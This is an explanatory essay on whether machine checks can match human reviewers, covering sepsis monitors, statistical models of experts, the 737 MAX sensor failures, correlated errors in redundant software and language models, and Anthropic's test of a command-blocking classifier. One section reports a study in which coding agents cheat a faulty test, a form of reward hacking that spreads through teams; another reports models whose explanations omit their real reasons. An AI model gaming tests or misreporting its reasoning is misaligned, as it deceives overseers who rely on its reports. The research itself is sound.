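A programmer could code these three lines in a few minutes, but the program would raise many false alarms. According to Militello, all of the early signs are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, whether or not the baby has the disease. The nurses therefore compared each sign with what was normal for that baby and searched the chart for a harmless explanation. The table leaves out this step, which is the hard one to program. The full list of signs also includes the look of the baby, the kind of vague description that the interviews were meant to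 make specific.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses, and suggested that two years might be enough to learn the strategies. If so, the knowledge is less rare than the word "intuition" implies, and it can be learned from many more people. But the less experienced group had only five nurses, so Militello could have missed a real difference.

Even when the signs to look for are written down, a person may still have to observe them. American Nurse describes the Newborn Scale of Sepsis, which scores a baby on eight clinical signs and five laboratory markers. Its developer wanted to help new nurses make their observations more objective. A computer can read the laboratory values and add up the score, but a nurse still has to observe the clinical signs unless the unit has suitable cameras or sensors.

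### A monitor that used a different signal

The machine check that doctors tested for newborn sepsis is a heart-rate monitor called HeRO, which wasn't based on the nurses' signs. It uses the electrocardiogram that intensive care units already record. Before a baby shows obvious symptoms of sepsis, the intervals between heartbeats often become less variable, with occasional brief slowings. According to *Heart Rate Characteristics Monitoring in the NICU*, the monitor continuously turns these changes into a score that estimates the baby's risk of a sepsis-like deterioration over the next 24 hours, as a multiple of the usual risk. The slowing of the heart is the only sign it shares with Militello's list. The score doesn't use the baby's colour, muscle tone or appearance.

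Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011) tested the monitor in *Mortality Reduction by Heart Rate Characteristic Monitoring*, a randomised trial with 3,003 babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth, in nine intensive care units. The monitor computed a score for every baby, but staff could see it for only half of them. Among babies whose score was hidden, 10.2% died, compared with 8.1% of those whose score was visible. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of the hospitals in the trial, described this as one life saved for every 48 babies monitored.

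The result is important but less certain than it sounds. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the number of days out of 120 that a baby was alive and off a ventilator, not deaths. That number rose from 93.8 to 95.9, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). The death rate fell by an estimated 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 39%, so the true benefit could be very small.

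Most later papers reanalyze the same data. Fairchild and colleagues (2013) looked at babies with a confirmed blood infection in *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*. About 20% of those whose score was hidden died within 30 days, compared with about 12% of those whose score was visible. If the monitor works by revealing infections earlier, a benefit should appear in this group. Swanson, King and colleagues examined the length of hospital stays in *Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay Reduction*. Both analyses make the trial's finding easier to interpret, but neither independently repeats the trial.

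The developers could build a successful monitor without writing down what nurses look for, because they had a measurable signal and records of which babies became ill. But the trial doesn't show that the monitor could replace a nurse. Babies in both groups had nurses, and a high score only prompted staff to examine the baby and consider antibiotics. The researchers counted deaths, so we can't tell from the trial how many of the illnesses that nurses caught the monitor would have caught on its own.

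### Copying the verdicts instead of the reasons

If experts can't reliably give their reasons, a programmer can ignore the reasons and fit a model to the verdicts. The method needs a set of past cases, each described by the same measurements, and the expert's rating of each case. The simplest model is linear:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the measurements, such as a patient's age or a test result. The b's are weights, which a computer chooses to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the expert's own, by minimising the sum of the squared differences. The calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, so the resulting formula copies how this expert tends to rate cases, including any bad habits.

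Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that a model fitted to a psychologist's judgments was usually a little more accurate than the psychologist. He used data on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings and compared both with the hospital diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the model was more accurate.

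The models also did well on cases not used to build them, which is the fairer test. When Goldberg built each model from half of the patients and tested it on the other half, the models still won 86% of the comparisons. When he built them from only a tenth of the patients, they won 72%.

His explanation is that people are inconsistent. Tired, bored or distracted, a psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, and these random variations can only reduce accuracy. The formula always gives the same answer to the same scores. It keeps the psychologist's general approach and removes the variation. Goldberg's mathematics shows when this is a good bargain. If accuracy is the correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, then:

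expert's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

- Rₑ is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the true diagnoses (0.46 here).
- Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the expert's ratings (0.77 on average).
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas (0.68).
- C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and of the ratings that the formulas leave unexplained (0.08). It measures any skill the expert has in reading patterns that a linear formula can't express.

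With these averages, the first part of the psychologist's accuracy comes to 0.24 and the second to 0.05, for a total of 0.29. (The actual average was 0.28, because the equation holds exactly for each psychologist but only roughly for averages.) The model's accuracy is 0.31. Copying the psychologist therefore lost the 0.05 of accuracy that came from skill with patterns and gained 0.07 by removing inconsistency. If C had been larger, or the psychologist more consistent, the model would have been less accurate than the psychologist.

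Neither the psychologists nor the models of them were good at the task, and a gain from 0.28 to 0.31 would not justify much by itself. Goldberg also found two methods that did better. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, and a model of that average did no better than the average itself, presumably because individual lapses had already cancelled out. A simple formula derived from real diagnoses, which added and subtracted five of the scores, reached 0.44. So when outcomes are available, it makes more sense to fit the model to them than to the expert. Copying an expert makes sense when outcomes are rare or arrive too late, as in Goldberg's example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre.

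The finding has held up well beyond one set of patients. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 249 judgement tasks in 86 articles and found that on average the linear model of a person outperformed the person. Robyn Dawes had gone further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), showing that even formulas that weight every measurement equally can predict better than clinical intuition. If crude weights do nearly as well as careful ones, the expert contributes mostly by knowing what to measure. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of notes on this literature, describes a procedure in which the researcher asks clinicians which features they look at and then fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from those features.

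A model of a reviewer's past verdicts can catch mistakes the reviewer makes through inattention. Suppose a pharmacist normally queries a certain combination of drugs but overlooks it at the end of a long shift. A model of her verdicts would probably query it every time. But if she has never known that the combination is dangerous, her verdicts won't reflect the danger, and the model will pass it too.

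### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist known for showing that formulas outperform clinicians, also gave the best-known argument for keeping the clinician. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this will drop the prediction at once, but the formula has no variable for broken legs, and no amount of data on ordinary evenings would have produced one.

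The same thing could happen with the heart-rate monitor. A nurse might know that a baby has just received a drug that makes the heartbeat more regular, which gives her a good reason to doubt a high score. The monitor can't account for the drug because its only input is the electrocardiogram.

Goldberg's study could not have revealed this weakness. The psychologists saw only the same 11 scores as the models, so they had no chance to notice a decisive extra fact like the broken leg. The study also measured accuracy by a correlation over 861 patients, which hardly changes if the model makes one terrible mistake. In work where a mistake can kill, that one patient may matter more than a slight improvement for the other 860.

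However, people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to do so too often. In several of the comparisons that Meehl collected, clinicians had more information than the formula and still did no better. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula introduced more errors than they corrected. The broken-leg argument therefore supports a narrow power to overrule the model, for facts that are both decisive and missing from its data. It gives little support to overruling the model because a case feels unusual.

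After the first case involving a broken leg, a programmer can add a variable for broken legs, but can't add variables for decisive facts that nobody has yet thought to record.

### When the rules are complete

In some fields, people can write down everything a reviewer needs to check. A formal proof is a chain of steps in a language so strict that a program called a proof checker can test each one against fixed rules of logic, with no need for judgement. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for AI models, because it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense. The checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to examine very thoroughly.

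A checker can establish that a proof supports the statement being proved, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. For software, the statement is a specification, which defines correctness precisely enough for a machine to test. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept a proof that it does.

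The largest example so far is from October 2026. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes but can try only some of the possible inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements that no input could cause a crash, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

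No human reviewer could match that within the specification, but the specification is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists its limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs of less than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that each test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use, or wrong output that causes no crash, such as an image decoder turning every picture upside down. To rule out wrong output, someone has to state what the right output is. The team did this for zlib, a widely used compression method, and proved that the version in the Linux kernel follows the published standard, but few programs have a standard that exact.

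Mathematicians have met the same problem with AI-written proofs. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 (13%) passed the proof checkers but did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Checkers still save a lot of work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, and nobody has read it or needs to read it to be sure that the steps are valid. A human reviewer has to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are a tiny fraction of the whole.

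### Criteria in ordinary language

Most reviewers' work is nothing like a proof. A pharmacist or nurse could often explain a criterion to a colleague, but for a long time a programmer couldn't encode it. Language models have made this less of a problem because they accept criteria in ordinary language. Companies already use written policies of this kind for models that approve the actions of coding agents.

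The nurses' method for the bowel infection would make a reasonable policy. The model might be instructed to alert a doctor if a baby has two early bowel signs and signs of infection, unless the chart contains a harmless explanation. A conventional program would need a list of every harmless explanation. A language model with access to the chart can apply the policy as written, and it can also account for a broken leg if someone has mentioned it in the notes.

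But the sentence doesn't define a harmless explanation, so the model now determines what counts as one case by case, and the policy's author may never find out how. The model can also get this wrong, as when the one Normand and colleagues tested mistook two tablet strengths for a duplication. A better-written policy would not necessarily prevent such errors.

Asking the model to explain its verdicts is of limited help. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. They gave other reasons, much like the people who preferred the stockings on the right. These were early models, and later ones may do this less, but a verdict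 that cites the policy might still have another cause. A better test is to change one fact in a case, for example by deleting the harmless explanation from the baby's chart, and see whether the verdict changes as the policy requires.

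## Does the second machine need different information from the first?

A machine check can apply a sound rule perfectly and still pass an error because the data it reads are wrong. A second program that reads the same data doesn't help, because it will reach the same wrong conclusion and the agreement will look like confirmation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two or more steps fail together because they share data, a design or a blind spot. Soviet engineers added a satellite with a different view of the missile fields to guard against such a failure.

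### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a vane on each side of its nose. Boeing's MCAS software pushed the nose down when the measured angle came close to a stall. MCAS read one vane at a time and kept the other as a standby. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, this was allowed because the safety analysis had rated MCAS as non-hazardous. That rating depended on the pilots, who were in effect the reviewers. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing, following official guidance, expected pilots to respond to a malfunction within three seconds.

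In October 2018, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a nearly new MAX with a faulty left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, on the evening of 28 October, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. Both systems were reading the same faulty sensor, so their agreement did not confirm a stall.

The crew contained the fault by using information that MCAS didn't have. The captain compared both pilots' displays with a separate standby instrument, concluded that his own display was wrong and handed control to the first officer. When the nose kept dropping, the captain cut power to the motor MCAS was using. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the trim by hand.

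After landing, the crew left the most important details out of the aircraft's log. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the incomplete entry was one reason the fault went unrepaired. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, met the same fault and did not cut the power to the motor. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another sensor failure, bringing the deaths from the two accidents to 346.

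The captain did catch the problem, but his check, like Petrov's, was unreliable because it depended on who was in the cockpit. It was also very easy to automate, since the aircraft already had a working sensor on the other side and a program needed only to detect that the two readings differed by 21 degrees.

### What a comparison of two sensors leaves out

AVweb's *737 MAX* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required Boeing's redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and limited how far it could push the nose down. If the readings differ by too much, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also lists a required alert to pilots when the sensors disagree. The limit on MCAS's power may be the most valuable of these changes, because it protects the aircraft even when nothing detects the fault.

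When two sensors disagree, the software can't determine which one is right. That is acceptable for MCAS, since the aircraft can fly without it and the safe response to any doubt is to switch it off, but not for a function that keeps the aircraft in the air. The comparison also detects nothing if both sensors are wrong in the same way, for example because ice has jammed both vanes or a workshop has miscalibrated both.

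Adding a third vane reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The Airbus A321 has three, and its computers reject a reading that differs from the other two. On a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao in November 2014, two vanes froze at nearly the same angle during the climb. The computers rejected the third vane's correct reading and pushed the nose down until the crew switched off part of the system.

A better third source would measure something else. AirInsight's *EASA endorses FAA modifications adding only minor additional restrictions* describes one candidate, a system that calculates speed and angle of attack from several other instruments when a sensor fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) let the MAX return to service without it, but pressed Boeing to improve the aircraft further. Boeing proposed software monitors that check the two vanes more thoroughly and a switch that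 lets pilots choose their source of air data. FlightGlobal reports that EASA accepted this proposal and acknowledged that there was "no formal requirement" for a third sensor.

American law now requires the system, which engineers call synthetic enhanced angle of attack. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), new MAX aircraft must have it starting one year after the FAA approves the largest model, the 737-10. Three years after that approval, no MAX may fly without it. CAPA's *EASA making 'very good progress' on validating 737 MAX 10* gives Boeing's target for the approval as the end of 2026, which would put the final deadline at the end of 2029.

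Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) reports that engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and its predecessor for failures of these sensors, and that the new monitors would have caught every one they found. This is a much broader test than replaying two famous crashes, though the result partly reflects hindsight if engineers used some of those failures to design the monitors.

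### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Programs can share faults just as sensors can, even when different people write them. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method is appealing because, if each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two given programs will fail together only once in a million.

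Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

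Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in only about 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, these rates would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed. One program written in Virginia failed 323 times, and one written in California failed in all of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together less than once on average.

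Some programmers had made the same mistake. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of those values. Other joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. These programs failed together because certain inputs were difficult, and different programmers made different mistakes in handling them.

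Supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, objected to the experiment. They said that Knight and Leveson had used students working casually on a small problem, with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported a failure rate. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which one of the critics had worked on. That study used a process close to the one the critics recommended and again found that failures were not independent. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and Knight and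 Leveson themselves said that their result might not extend to other applications.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection that matters more for machine checks. He argued that two programs that fail with different wrong answers have not misled anyone, because the disagreement is visible. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has still failed. That is true of a flight computer, but a check that can stop an action benefits from any disagreement. However, Joseph's argument doesn't apply to a check that only approves or rejects, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

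Extra programs still help. A single program in the experiment failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a majority vote of three failed in about 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in roughly 0.0001% of cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) likewise concluded in their review of the field, *Modeling software design diversity*, that using different versions brings some gain but that nobody can assume independence.

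Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long for anyone to test directly. If two programs failed independently, a company could avoid that test by testing each program to a modest standard and multiplying their failure probabilities. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at this level either.

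### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why programs written separately can fail together. Let q(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, if we pick its programmer at random. Two programmers who work separately will both fail on x with probability q(x) × q(x). Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives:

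chance that both fail = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

E stands for the average over inputs. E[q] is a program's overall failure rate, and (E[q])² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(q), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so the true rate is never below the independent one, and the two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

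Suppose two programs each fail 10% of the time on the same difficult tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. But both fail with probability 10% × 10% = 1% on the difficult tenth, which is 0.1% of all inputs, or ten times as often. If one program checks the other, it will miss 10% of the other's errors, although its own failure rate is only 1%.

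In this model, programs fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others, even though the programmers never meet, copy each other or read the same textbook. Adding more programs doesn't always help, because on an input that most programmers would get wrong, each additional vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Two methods that fail on different inputs

If two programs come from different methods, an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the model to cover this. With q_A(x) and q_B(x) as the chances of failure under methods A and B:

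chance that both fail = E[q_A × q_B] = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If method A fails only on one tenth of inputs, 10% of the time, and method B does the same on a different tenth, each fails on 1% of inputs overall, but they never fail together.

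A person and a program are a promising pair because fatigue affects only the person and an odd note is more likely to mislead the program. In the invented pharmacy with 20 faulty prescriptions, the pharmacist missed 10 and the machine missed 6. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed 3 of the same prescriptions on average, but they had only 2 in common. Researchers can measure whether a real pair does this well by comparing which cases each one misses, as some have done for human and AI readings of mammograms.

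The advantage disappears if both reviewers rely on the same wrong record. If a patient's chart omits an allergy, neither the pharmacist nor the program can find it there, but the pharmacist can ask the patient. A check needs different data to catch an error in the data, though a different method may be enough to catch an error in reasoning. The formula also assumes that the reviewers judge separately. A pharmacist who sees the program's approval first may look less carefully, which makes the two more likely to miss the same errors.

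### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started generating many versions from one specification, which used to be too expensive for most systems that weren't safety-critical. Companies also use one model to check another's work, and often choose models from different developers in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

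*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often different models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of results, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies could also agree closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

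More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of similarity and found the same trend across 130 models. They also showed how this similarity distorts checking. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, acting as judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, even though the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

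Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this trend. If a key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, as happened in Ahuja's study. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be of this kind. The models in both studies are also old, so the trend may not have continued.

Growing similarity doesn't mean that shared errors become more common overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

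chance that both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3, will both accept 3.7%. If better models each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, both will accept 2.6%. The system is safer with the better pair, but the check is less useful because each model catches only 47% of the other's errors, down from 63%.

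Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 openly available models, using each model's internal activity to judge claims. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one from another company.

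They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A user can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Using a panel of models helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The paper calculates how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to with a standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an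 unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on this task. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

Averaging over pairs of models can also hide the cases in which they all fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that on open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions, all the models were wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations suggested. When the science questions were multiple choice, at least one model was nearly always right. Most real checking is more like answering open-ended questions.

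### Cheating that spreads between agents

The models in these studies answered separately. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often work in teams and read each other's output, which can create new shared errors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one automated test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

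Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then let agents running the same model see a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the tests had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

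Adding an AI reviewer solved only part of the problem. The reviewer read the code and approved just 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. A team that measured only the reviewer's catches would have missed this effect. The experiment does not show that reviewers also learn to cheat, because Vaid measured cheating only among the agents doing the work.

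In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Three rounds after one planted agent began cheating, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if the honest ones posted warnings about the faulty test.

Cutting off the shared history also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had started with an empty record, and 39% when a fresh agent took over the new problem with only its predecessor's notes.

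## How can one test whether a machine would have made the human's catch?

The most direct test is to give a person and a machine the same errors separately and record which ones each catches. In August 2026, Anthropic published such a comparison for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. The agent had been asking users to approve its commands one at a time. Anthropic wanted to replace these approvals with a classifier, an AI model that blocks commands if they look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

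### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The classifier judged the same commands.

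People blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also gives the number that only the classifier blocked (800) and the number that only a person blocked (6). The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

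The match rate is 137 ÷ 143, or 95.8%. With only 143 catches, the 95% confidence interval is 91.1% to 98.1%. This interval may be too narrow, since Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, the classifier probably treated each copy alike, and the test provided less information than 143 separate catches would.

Of the 910 commands that people approved, the classifier blocked 800, or 87.9%. So the commands that people caught were also somewhat easier for the classifier to catch.

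If either the person or the classifier could have blocked a command, the number blocked would have risen from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

McNemar's test compares two reviewers using only the cases on which they disagreed, here 806 commands. Two equally good reviewers would split these about evenly, so a split of 800 to 6 is very unlikely to be luck.

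### What the experiment leaves open

The match rate is high partly because the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands. A person who caught all 1,053, including the 116 that the classifier allowed, would have lowered the match rate to 89.0%, the same as the classifier's catch rate. A security specialist might have come much closer to catching them all than these testers, who were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. The testers' attention also faded. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Shorter sessions would therefore have improved the testers' results.

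The experiment also used only one kind of error, a single command that was dangerous on its face. It didn't include a series of harmless-looking commands that do damage together, or a command that is dangerous because of something only the user knows.

Anthropic reports no false alarms from the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have a match rate of 100%. Anyone who quotes a match rate should also measure how often the machine flags safe cases.

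Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a more neutral study would probably find a difference in the same direction. The 95.8% match rate is much less certain to hold with other people and other commands.

### Errors that never enter the record

Most organisations have no such experiment, but they do have records of errors that their reviewers caught. They could run the machine on those records, but it could at best tie with the reviewers, because the records leave out every error the reviewers missed. Suppose Anthropic had only a log of the 143 commands that people blocked. The classifier would have scored 95.8% on the log, although it caught 89.0% of all the commands. The log would have left out the 110 commands that both missed and the 800 that only the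 classifier caught.

This is a selection problem because the reviewer whom the machine may replace has already determined which errors are in the test. Other methods cover other cells of the two-by-two table.

| Method | Caught by both | Caught only by the person | Caught only by the machine | Caught by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded catches | Counts | Counts | Omits | Omits |
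| Replay of errors that surfaced later | Omits | Omits | Counts | Counts those that surfaced |
| Seeded errors | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts, for the kinds planted |
| Shadow running | Counts | Counts | Counts, if someone investigates | Omits, unless someone audits |
| Simulated takeovers | Counts | Counts | Omits | Counts as real collisions |

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Biologists have a method for counting animals they never caught. According to Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised it in 1896 for fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and it works for any search by two people or agents. For errors, let n₁ be the number that the person caught, n₂ the number that the machine caught and m the number that both caught. If the machine catches the same share of the person's catches as it does of all N errors, then m ÷ n₁ = n₂ ÷ N,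 and so:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With Anthropic's numbers, 143 × 937 ÷ 137 gives about 978 dangerous commands. The true number was 1,053, so the estimate is 7% too low. The method is meant to find how many dangerous commands both reviewers missed, and there the error is much larger. Together they caught 943, so the method implies that 35 got past both, when in fact 110 did.

The estimate is too low because the catches were correlated. If the classifier had caught the commands that people caught at the same 89.0% rate as the others, the overlap would have been about 127 and the formula would have given the right total. The actual overlap was 137, and a larger overlap makes the formula give a smaller total. Such estimates are usually too low because reviewers, like Knight and Leveson's programs, tend to fail on the same cases.

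Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested such estimates on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low. No version of the method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and a person paired with a machine makes only two. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use the method to count cases of disease missing from registers, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. With only two, the result is best treated as a minimum.

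### Replaying old cases

A replay gives the machine the case as it stood before the reviewer saw it. The results can be far worse than Anthropic's. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents in plain language how to behave in a software project. They checked whether three AI reviewers would raise the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about those changes. The best AI reviewer raised 3.9% of them and the worst 1.3%. Together, the three raised 6.9%.

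That match rate is close to zero, but it isn't comparable with 95.8%. Many of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule should exist at all, and roughly a third were about something missing from the file. Two good human reviewers might also raise different points about the same file, so the match rate should be compared with how often a second person would have matched the first. The scoring was also strict, since an AI reviewer had to raise the same concern in the same direction. For ordinary code, *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found that the best of eight models detected 31% of the issues human reviewers had flagged.

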